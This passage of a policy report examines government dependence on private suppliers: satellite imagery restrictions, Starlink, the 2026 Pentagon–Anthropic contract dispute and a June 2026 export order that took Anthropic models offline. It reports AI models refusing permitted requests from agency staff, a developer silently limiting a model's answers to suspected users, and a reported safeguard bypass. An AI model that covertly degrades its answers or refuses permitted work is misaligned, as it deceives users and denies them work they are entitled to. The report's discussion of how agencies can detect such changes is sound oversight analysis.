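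| Time to switch | Days or weeks | Months or years | Short for code scans, longer for a model built into other products |
| Remote control | The firm can stop new reports but not take back old ones | The supplier can change or stop the product everywhere | The same as for cloud suppliers |
| Who learns first | Often the firm | Usually the supplier, unless a customer has good logs | Often the developer |

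A frontier AI developer resembles Microsoft in 2023 more than Mandiant in 2013, because it runs the service, keeps the records and can usually tell who has misused its model when outsiders cannot. To check a developer's account of an incident, an agency will need its own logs of what it sent to the model and what came back. It will have to start collecting them before the incident, and its staff will have to study them, as the State Department's did.

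How a company defines a vulnerability can affect whether it reports what it finds. FireEye sent no formal warning in 2019 because it did not consider its discovery a vulnerability. AI developers have also begun to find weaknesses, including in cryptography, and a reporting rule limited to vulnerabilities would not cover new attack methods that their models invent.

In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven attacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A board set up by law would be harder to abolish than one created by presidential order. It would also need the power to compel evidence, because an AI developer, like the telecom companies, may hold the only full record of what happened.

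## What does reliance on commercial satellite imagery show?

American companies need a federal license to photograph the Earth from orbit, and the license lets officials limit what the companies photograph and sell. Security firms such as Mandiant work under no such rule. In practice, the US government has mostly paid satellite companies or asked them for what it wanted, and other states that rely on the same images have had little influence.

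### From spy satellites to a catalog

At first only governments could photograph the ground from space. The United States began in 1960 with CORONA, a secret program aimed at the Soviet Union, and in 1972 it launched the first Landsat, a civilian satellite for studying crops and the environment. Landsat's images had a resolution of about 80 meters, so smaller objects did not show up separately. Congress tried to hand Landsat to a private operator in 1984, but the government took the program back in 1992 after a funding dispute. By then a French company, Spot Image, was selling images with 10-meter resolution.

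The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite*, written in early 2002, covers this history up to Ikonos, a satellite that the Colorado company Space Imaging launched in 1999. Its black-and-white images had a resolution of 0.82 meters, sharp enough to pick out a car. Newspapers could buy one for $500, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Spy satellites took better pictures, but the government had few of them and kept their images secret. The Pentagon could give a commercial image to a coalition partner or an aid agency without revealing anything about its own satellites.

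### Licenses and shutter control

The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 requires operators of private American imaging satellites to get a license from the Commerce Department, protect national security, report significant deals with foreign customers, and offer each government raw images of its own territory at a reasonable price.

*US Policy on Foreign Access to Remote Sensing Space Capabilities* (1994), a directive from President Clinton, required operators to keep a record of everything they had pointed their satellites at in the past year and let the government see it. Washington might therefore learn that a foreign ministry had ordered pictures of a border. Under the best-known condition, shutter control, the commerce secretary could order a company to limit what it collected or distributed if the defense secretary found that national security might be at risk, or if the secretary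 of state found the same for foreign policy or international obligations. Cabinet members who disagreed could appeal to the president. A cover memo to Clinton acknowledged that agencies disputed whether the 1992 act left the commerce secretary any discretion once the other two had decided, and that the directive would leave the question open.

The United States ties some limits on commercial satellite imagery to what foreign companies can supply, so the limits loosen as those companies improve. The Kyl-Bingaman amendment, which Congress passed in 1996, bars American companies from selling images of Israel that are sharper than those already sold elsewhere. KeepTrack (2026) reports that officials eased the limit from two meters to 0.4 meters because foreign firms were already selling better pictures. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026), the government revised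 its general rules in 2020 to narrow shutter control, its power to restrict imaging. It acknowledged that foreign satellites could supply much of the same data and promised to confine any restriction to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary".

### The Ikonos purchase

When the United States began bombing Afghanistan on October 7, 2001, it had the power to restrict the commercial satellite Ikonos but did not use it. Instead, the Pentagon's National Imagery and Mapping Agency bought exclusive rights to the satellite's images of the region.

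The government bought the imagery instead of using shutter control mainly because it risked losing in court. Shutter control looked like prior restraint, a government ban on publishing something in advance, which American courts almost never allow. According to Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism*, an association of broadcast journalists had promised to challenge the first use of the power. The contract left them no order to challenge, and UPI (2001) called the deal "checkbook shutter control". The Congressional Research Service added that an order could have badly hurt a company that was not yet profitable, whereas a purchase kept it in business.

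People disagreed about the motive for the agreement. Space Imaging's chief executive said in AFCEA's *Commercial Imagery Aids Afghanistan Operations* that the company had started the talks, which grew out of discussions in August about a volume discount. Critics pointed to the timing. Creative Loafing Tampa Bay dated the decision to October 11, after reports of heavy civilian casualties from an overnight raid, and reported that the parties backdated the agreement to the start of the bombing. Both accounts could be accurate, since the agency may have wanted priority use of the satellite and also welcomed the lack of public images.

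Published figures for the price differ as well. Aviation Week's *SHUTTER CONTROL* gave $1,912,500 a month. AFCEA gave more than $1.9 million, plus $20 for each square kilometer of imagery delivered. UPI reported the same $20 rate with a minimum of 10,000 square kilometers, or $200,000, but said only that the first month's deal was worth more than $1 million. NIMA refused to say what it had paid. The figures are consistent if about $1.9 million bought exclusivity and the imagery cost extra, which would bring the first month to at least $2.1 million.

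Afghanistan covers about 650,000 square kilometers, so buying one full set of images at $20 per square kilometer would have cost $13 million. NIMA bought exclusive rights to every Ikonos image of the country for about a seventh of that. It could do so because no other American company sold images as sharp. A rival, DigitalGlobe, launched a satellite on October 18 and expected it to be ready in mid-January. The Congressional Research Service warned that exclusive purchases and shutter control would both become less effective as the number of foreign satellites grew.

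### Firms that live on one buyer

The government then made larger and longer commitments. NIMA guaranteed Space Imaging at least $120 million over three years, according to SpaceNews, and in 2003 it gave DigitalGlobe a contract that could be worth $500 million or more. NIMA (2003) described the second deal as a move beyond buying off-the-shelf images. The agency helped pay for satellites that DigitalGlobe had yet to build, and in return got assured access and priority in deciding where they pointed. The White House's *U.S. COMMERCIAL REMOTE SENSING POLICY* (2003) replaced Clinton's directive that April, and Route Fifty's *White House sets new policy on remote-sensing systems* (2003) described it as a response to the government's growing reliance on private satellites.

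The companies also came to rely on the government, as a budget cut showed. In 2010 the government signed ten-year contracts worth up to $7.3 billion with DigitalGlobe and GeoEye, the successor to Space Imaging. Two years later it cut spending, mostly on GeoEye's contract, and DigitalGlobe bought the weakened company in early 2013. That left the government with one American supplier of the sharpest images. DigitalGlobe later became part of Maxar, now called Vantor.

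In May 2022 the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and runs American spy satellites, split its commercial imagery purchases among Maxar, Planet and BlackSky. The contracts can last ten years and could be worth up to $3.24 billion for Maxar and about $1 billion for BlackSky. The totals could be lower because the office can decline to extend the contracts after five years and can spend only what Congress provides. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting the program by about 30 percent for the following year.

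Some operators earn as much as 59 percent of their revenue from US defense and intelligence work, according to a New York Times investigation relayed in *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Рудич, 2026). If such a company lost 30 percent of that work, its revenue would fall by about 18 percent, while its satellites would cost as much to run as before. The Satellite Industry Association (2022) complained that agencies consistently underfund commercial imagery. The association represents the sellers, but what happened to GeoEye supports its complaint.

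### Ukraine on a borrowed account

In March 2025, after a public quarrel with Ukraine's president, President Trump paused intelligence support for Ukraine. The US government also suspended Ukrainian users' access to a portal where it shares unclassified commercial satellite images, many of them from Maxar. Washington had bought these images, so Ukraine had no contract of its own to enforce. Maxar kept its customer and its income, so it had little commercial reason to object.

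The suspension lasted about a week, until Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal. Ukrainian staff could still use pictures they had already downloaded, but these could not show newer troop movements. They also had other sources, including a Finnish radar satellite company. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that companies such as Vantor then saw more interest from governments that wanted their own "sovereign" satellites.

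### The 2026 blackout over Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Planet, whose more than 200 satellites photograph most of the Earth's land once a day, then restricted its images of the region in three steps. On March 6 it began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf by four days. On March 11 it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. On April 4 it stopped releasing new images of the region indefinitely, with case-by-case exceptions.

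Planet Labs said the March delays were its own decision, made after talks with experts inside and outside the government. In April it told customers that the government had asked every provider to withhold images "voluntarily". Vantor, however, said that nobody in Washington had contacted it and that it was applying its own long-standing rules for conflicts (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*).

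The government asked Planet to restrict imagery instead of issuing a shutter control order, and according to the Columbia Journalism Review it has never formally issued one. The 2020 promise to restrict the smallest area for the shortest time applies to formal orders but not to requests, and a request leaves customers with no order to challenge. When Planet agreed to the request, defense and intelligence work was the fastest-growing part of its business.

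Officials feared that Iran would use commercial satellite images to target American troops. The Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iran had used American imagery, and several news outlets reported that Iran was getting pictures from China and targeting data from Russia. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, thought a two-week delay solved the targeting problem and suspected that embarrassment was the reason for the indefinite hold. Early images had exposed a strike on a school that killed 175 people. Lair's argument about the delay is strong for ships and troops, which move, but weaker for radar stations and hangars, because a month-old picture of them still helps an attacker.

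The damage soon became public despite the blackout. The Washington Post counted 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American sites. It used pictures that Iran had published and checked them against older Planet images and newer ones from the European Union's Copernicus satellites.

In July, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet was restoring its Middle East service. But in November, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) described restrictions across the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, so the July change was either partial or temporary. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), the House Intelligence Committee has asked for a plan to regulate the industry more tightly. Kevin O'Connell, who has led the US Office of Space Commerce,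 pointed out that China can easily sell pictures of the same places.

The Gulf states, which are American partners, lost access to current American commercial images of their own territory while under Iranian fire. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) argues that their alternatives only changed which countries they depended on. The United Arab Emirates already had radar satellites that Washington cannot switch off, but it had built them with Iceye, a Finnish company. By July, European export authorities had delayed images of the Gulf of Oman at Washington's request. Saudi Arabia signed a defense pact with Turkey and Pakistan, which both operate imaging satellites, but Pakistan's were all launched on Chinese rockets.

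### Starlink, a service with no substitute

Ukraine could replace some American satellite images with Finnish or French ones, but it has had no such alternative to Starlink, the satellite internet network run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Its army has used Starlink since the first days of the 2022 invasion to talk to units and fly drones. In autumn 2022 Musk said SpaceX could not pay for the service indefinitely, then relented, and the Pentagon signed a contract for it in 2023.

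Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had switched off Starlink coverage near Crimea during a Ukrainian attack with naval drones. Musk replied that the area had no coverage and that he had refused a request to extend it there. Isaacson accepted the correction. Even by Musk's account, a company's owner decided whether a government would have a connection for its attack.

| Test | Commercial imagery | Starlink in Ukraine |
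|---|---|---|
| Importance | High for tracking troops and damage, less so for a state with its own spy satellites | Very high, because units coordinate through it |
| Alternatives | American, European and Asian sellers, often with less frequent pictures | None of similar reach |
| Time to switch | Days to buy another firm's picture, years to launch a satellite | Years |
| Remote control | The company or its host state can stop new images but not erase old ones | SpaceX can cut off a terminal or an area at once |
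| Who learns first | The company, and a government that can inspect its order records | SpaceX, which can see where terminals are in use |

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The closest parallel between frontier AI and satellite imagery is the position of third countries. A ministry or power company abroad that uses an American model through a US government program can lose access in two ways. The United States can act against the supplier, as it did with its June 2026 export control order, or close an account it controls, as it did with Ukraine's imagery account. A direct contract with the developer protects only against the second.

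The comparison is looser on licensing. A satellite operator knows before launch what the government may later demand of it, but frontier AI developers have no obvious federal equivalent of the 1992 license. Washington got some of what it did from Anthropic in 2026, such as a slower expansion of access to Mythos, through talks, as it had with Planet.

The US government has much less financial leverage over frontier AI developers than over satellite imagery firms. An imagery firm that angers the government risks up to 59 percent of its revenue, while frontier developers earn most of theirs from other customers. Officials who want an AI developer to comply therefore have to rely more on legal powers.

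The U.S. limit on the resolution of commercial satellite images of Israel suggests how long a restriction on AI might last. The government loosened it after foreign firms began selling sharper images. Open-weight models trail the most advanced models by only months, so a ban on exporting an American model would slow foreign attackers for about that long, while allied defenders who relied on the model would have to switch immediately. Officials would also struggle to define a limit for AI, because image resolution is a single number, but a measure of a model's cyber skill depends on which tests they choose.

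Satellites are also few and easy to find. Amateurs track them, and a government can count a rival's, but nobody can count the copies of an AI model once its developer has published the weights.

A buyer of satellite images keeps them, which is how the Washington Post could compare new damage with Planet's earlier images. An agency also keeps the results of its old code scans, but its programmers change the code every week, so last month's scan doesn't show the flaws they have added since.

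## Can a company set limits on how a government uses its model?

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over limits that the company had written into its government contracts. Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for autonomous killing or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Two federal courts have since ruled differently on the designation, under different laws.

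### The terms before the dispute

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. By then Anthropic had spent 18 months being vetted for a top secret clearance. In July 2025 it received one of the Pentagon's four contracts with frontier AI developers.

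The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the rules for Claude Gov. They were looser than the rules for ordinary customers and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection, and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself, but neither prohibition affected network defense.

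The two prohibitions were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

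OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and CEPA reported that Google later joined OpenAI and xAI in allowing classified use for essentially any lawful purpose. OpenAI had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" with the Pentagon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, though as the head of a rival company he was not a neutral judge of the contract.

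### From a deadline to a designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27 for Anthropic to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

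Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began cutting off Claude within days.

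The formal letter reached Anthropic on March 4. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Anthropic told the court that the full set of restrictions would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government argued that Anthropic's growing revenue showed the harm was small, but that growth came after a judge blocked the orders.

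Hegseth's announcement went much further than the law allowed. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm's summary, the Justice Department told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. It said they could also use Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. The government eventually conceded that no statute supported the ban on all commercial activity.

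### The Pentagon's argument

The government's argument starts with accountability. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and the law limits what those forces may do. On this view, a vendor that forbids a lawful use is replacing the decision of accountable officials with its own. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Anthropic accepted much of the government's premise, and Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. They disagreed about whether that authority entitles the Pentagon to any particular company's product.

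The Pentagon also argued that the two limits were too vague to plan around. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reports that the Pentagon complained nobody could say exactly what counted as mass surveillance or a fully autonomous weapon. A system that shoots down incoming drones faster than a person can react might or might not count as a fully autonomous weapon. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception, but an officer under attack can't wait for that call.

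The next premise was that Anthropic could alter Claude and so fail soldiers who relied on it. Michael warned in a March 2 memo that the company might disable the model or change its behavior mid-operation. Anthropic replied that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The government then raised a different concern instead, that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral judgments into a future version.

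Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made a more modest argument on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court. Thayer accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but objected to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor the military relies on for its missions keeps control over lawful uses.

The government's argument is weakest where it moves from uncertainty to a formal finding of risk. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and said a loss of trust set Anthropic apart. That is a good reason to buy from another company, but the Pentagon needed a further reason to use a power that Congress had designed to guard against sabotage.

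### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's first premise was that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and that the company knew from its own training and testing how the model fails. The Pentagon also tests models, and it knows far more about combat. But a buyer that wants to use a product in a way its maker considers unsafe is in a weak position to demand the maker's cooperation.

The surveillance limit was based on a different premise, that "lawful" is too low a standard. Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. One objection is that Congress should close gaps in the law, because a company can change its policy at will and is accountable to nobody for it. But until Congress does so, the company still has to decide what it will sell.

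Anthropic concluded from these premises that it could decline to sell for those two uses, as any seller might. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth had said there were many vendors to choose from, which supports Anthropic's claim that its refusal blocked nothing. But a Defense official told Axios that the talks had continued only because "these guys are that good".

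The company's final claim was that the government had punished it for speaking out. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports an argument by the company's lawyer that a government unhappy with a model can decline to buy it without issuing a declaration that damages the maker's reputation. The ban on all federal use is strong evidence for the claim of punishment, because it covers agencies that have no use for autonomous weapons, such as the one that regulates housing finance.

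### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two separate legal powers, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. It filed both lawsuits on March 9. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the government's orders on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it 2–1 on September 25.

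| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 power over the Pentagon's national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct can be a supply-chain risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Notice to the company | Anthropic should have had it beforehand | The Pentagon gave it promptly, with a fair chance to reply |
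| Result | Lin set aside the designation and the wider bans | The exclusion from Pentagon systems stands |

Lin held that the older law covers hidden sabotage by an adversary, not open disagreement over contract terms. The law requires the defense secretary to determine that no milder measure would work and to explain this to Congress, but Hegseth's notices contained no such explanation. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it one business day after Hegseth ordered the result.

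On free speech, Lin relied heavily on timing and the government's own words. The two prohibitions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. Michael wrote in his memo that the danger had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security days before declaring it a threat. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

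In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion focused on Anthropic's influence over Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, noted that Anthropic admits to training restrictions into the model and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing military operation. The majority concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

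The two courts drew different conclusions from many of the same facts. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin gave this little weight because staff were using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the dispute over the military operation, Lin found only that an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking with a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude. Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

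Much of the disagreement is about when a company has control. Lin focused on the period after delivery, when Anthropic cannot change an installed model, while Katsas focused on the period before, when the company decides what the model will refuse. Both were right on the facts, and the Pentagon's uncertainty about future versions was real. Whether that uncertainty amounts to a supply-chain risk depends on how broadly one reads the 2018 act, whose definition includes sabotage and malicious changes but also the phrase "otherwise manipulate".

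The rulings on speech are also easier to reconcile than they look. The evidence of punishment is strongest for the ban covering all agencies and contractors, and weaker for the exclusion from the Pentagon's own systems, which Hegseth might have ordered because of the contract term alone.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the act's definition of a supply-chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law & Crime reported that at the May hearing Henderson could not see, "for the life of me", any evidence that Anthropic had acted maliciously.

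Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticized the majority's reading, objecting that the judges had relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling left other contractors less certain about where they stand. If refusing a contract term can help make a supplier a security risk, a company has to consider that before it negotiates.

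On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would agree because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and this one concerns military buying, where judges are usually most reluctant to intervene. When the panel refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

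### Using a supplier while excluding it

Despite the designation, the NSA was using Mythos Preview in April. One of the two sources for Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* said other parts of the Pentagon were using the model too. The 180 days for removing Anthropic's products had not run out, but Mythos Preview was a new product, announced a month after the designation.

Meanwhile, the White House was negotiating access for civilian agencies. On April 17, seven weeks after Trump said the government would not do business with Anthropic again, Amodei met the White House chief of staff and the treasury secretary. One administration official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted the company's models. The Energy Department, for example, worried about Chinese attacks on the power grid and had no dispute with Anthropic over weapons. A second official complained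 that Anthropic was using fear of Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government" and that it was succeeding.

The second official was describing leverage, but it was limited. The government's need for Mythos got Anthropic talking with the White House again within weeks, but Anthropic did not get the Pentagon contract it wanted, and the Pentagon did not withdraw the designation.

The Mythos talks also helped Anthropic in court. Lin cited them as evidence that officials did not truly fear sabotage, and the government submitted nothing to explain them. But an agency could reasonably distrust a supplier in combat and still use its model to scan code, because a refused scan delays work by an afternoon, while a refusal during an operation could get people killed. That risk would justify keeping Claude out of weapons systems, but not Trump's order to every agency.

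### Contract terms, refusals and silent changes

A developer can limit how customers use its model by writing rules into the contract, training or filtering the model to refuse certain requests, or making the model less helpful without telling anyone. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was formally about contract rules, but much of the argument in court was about the other two methods. A developer that agrees to contract terms allowing "all lawful uses" can still deliver a model that refuses some of them.

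A government can read contract terms before it signs, but the developer has difficulty detecting a breach. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude Gov, so it would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak or a contractor. The government still faces the risk that a company may later interpret a vague term more strictly than the government expected.

A government will usually notice when a model refuses a task, but by then it may be too late. It can find refusals earlier by testing the model on realistic tasks. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model this way before approving it. The CDC, by contrast, discovered during its work in 2025 that the commercial model refused some of its requests.

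In June 2026, Anthropic admitted that it had restricted a model without telling the affected users. *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes how the new model, Fable 5, had been limiting its answers to users suspected of trying to copy the technology. Anthropic apologized on June 11, shortly before a US export order led it to switch the model off. Fable 5 also drew criticism for refusing cybersecurity questions and passing them to weaker models. Users could see this restriction and complain about it, unlike the hidden one.

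Anthropic aimed the hidden limit at suspected copiers of a commercial product, and nothing suggests that it has done the same to a government. Still, the episode strengthens the Pentagon's general worry and weakens any assurance that a developer would always tell its customers about a limit.

An agency can check for silent changes by repeatedly scoring a model on tasks with known answers. Suppose it keeps 200 samples of flawed code and the model normally finds the flaw in 80 percent of them. Chance alone will move the score, typically by about

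√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) ≈ 2.8 percentage points

If the score falls to 70 percent, the agency should suspect a change, because the drop is more than three times the typical chance variation. A fall to 77 percent could easily be luck. The agency would need about 700 samples for a three-point drop to be twice the typical chance variation.

Even a large test can miss a limit aimed at particular users. The Fable 5 limit depended on who seemed to be asking, so routine tests from an unsuspected account would probably have shown nothing. A security agency might trigger such a limit because probing software for weaknesses can look like preparing an attack. To detect it, the agency would have to test from the accounts its staff use and have a person or a second model recheck some of their daily work. In code scanning, a silent limit would show up only as flaws the model failed to report, so flawed code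 could look clean.

| Limit | How a government can find it | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | By reading the contract before signing | How the company will interpret vague wording |
| Refusal | By trying realistic tasks, or when the model refuses | Refusals on tasks that nobody tried |
| Silent change to a hosted model | By repeatedly scoring it on known answers | Small drops, and limits aimed at particular users |
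| Silent change in a new version on the government's own machines | By testing before installation | Behavior that appears only in untested situations |

The last two rows show why the delivery method matters more than the contract's wording. When a government runs a model itself, its staff can take their time testing a new version and keep the old one if they prefer it, whereas hosted access gives them no such pause.

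Network defenders are much more likely to run into AI developers' filters on cybersecurity work than Anthropic's two contract limits, which were never likely to affect them. Developers set these filters themselves and can tighten them for everyone at once. An agency that wants warning before a tighter filter makes its scans fail would need a contract that requires notice, and its own tests to check that the notice is complete.

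## What happens when a government cuts off a model its own defenders use?

In June 2026, a US government order forced two Anthropic models offline worldwide within hours. The order applied only to foreigners, but Americans who defend government networks also lost access. By contrast, when a developer tightens a filter, the rest of the model keeps working.

### Nineteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Fable 5, which has heavy cybersecurity filters, went on general sale, while a small group of Project Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer filters. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, then reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the report to Treasury Secretary Scott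 Bessent.

About a day later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a license to provide either model to any "foreign person" anywhere and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick gave no reason for the order.

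Anthropic did not know its users' nationalities. As the R Street Institute pointed out, people sign up with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location. By midnight the company had switched off both models for everyone, but its other models kept running.

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to the organizations on an attached list and to their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use it again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list contained more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies.

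The government lifted its controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Some accounts therefore date the end of the episode to June 30 and others to July 1.

| Users | Model | Access returned | Days without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed US companies and agencies | Mythos 5 | From June 26 | About 14 |
| Other Glasswing partners | Mythos 5 | July 1 or later | 19 or more |
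| General public | Fable 5 | July 1 | 19 |

### Two accounts of the trigger

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly gave the government's account, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarized for the legal site Lawfare. Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had found a grave problem. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and they turned to export controls as a last resort when the company refused. He accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had responded recklessly (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

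Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem involving a few minor, already known software flaws. It later reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It did not deny that, before sending the letter, officials had asked it to act.

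On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask when the department had first raised its concern, whether Anthropic had seen the evidence, and whether it had had a chance to fix the problem (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). The answers would settle much of the dispute. For now, Anthropic's comparison with other models is the more detailed evidence, although the company ran the tests itself and stood to benefit from the result.

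Officials may also have had a separate worry about China. Semafor reported that they thought Mythos had gone to partners with close Chinese links, reportedly including a South Korean telecom company. Another report claimed that a China-linked group had gained access to the model, though *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) described that report as resting on a single source. Anthropic said officials had never raised the alleged access with it. Lutnick's June 26 letter gives the China explanation some support, because he wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks". In export control, diversion means a controlled item reaching someone who was not supposed to have it, which sounds more like a leak through a partner than a weak filter.

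### What the state's own defenders lost

Defense One reported that the NSA's red teams lost access to Mythos 5 in June and that some of the agency's analysts learned they would lose it too. Earlier versions may have stayed available.

The NSA hires only US citizens, and the order did not stop Anthropic from serving citizens. The agency's teams most likely lost access because they used the same service as everyone else, and the company withdrew it from everyone. A copy running on the NSA's own machines, for staff whose nationality the agency had already checked, would have been much easier to keep.

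How much each team lost depended on what it could use instead. The agency in the worked example, which scans 400 repositories a week, would have missed 800 scans in 14 days if it had no other model. If it had gone back to Mythos Preview or Opus 4.8, it could have kept scanning and missed only the flaws that the older model failed to find. Most defenders on Mythos 5 had used it for only three days, and few can have rebuilt their work around it. A red team partway through a test would have felt the loss more.

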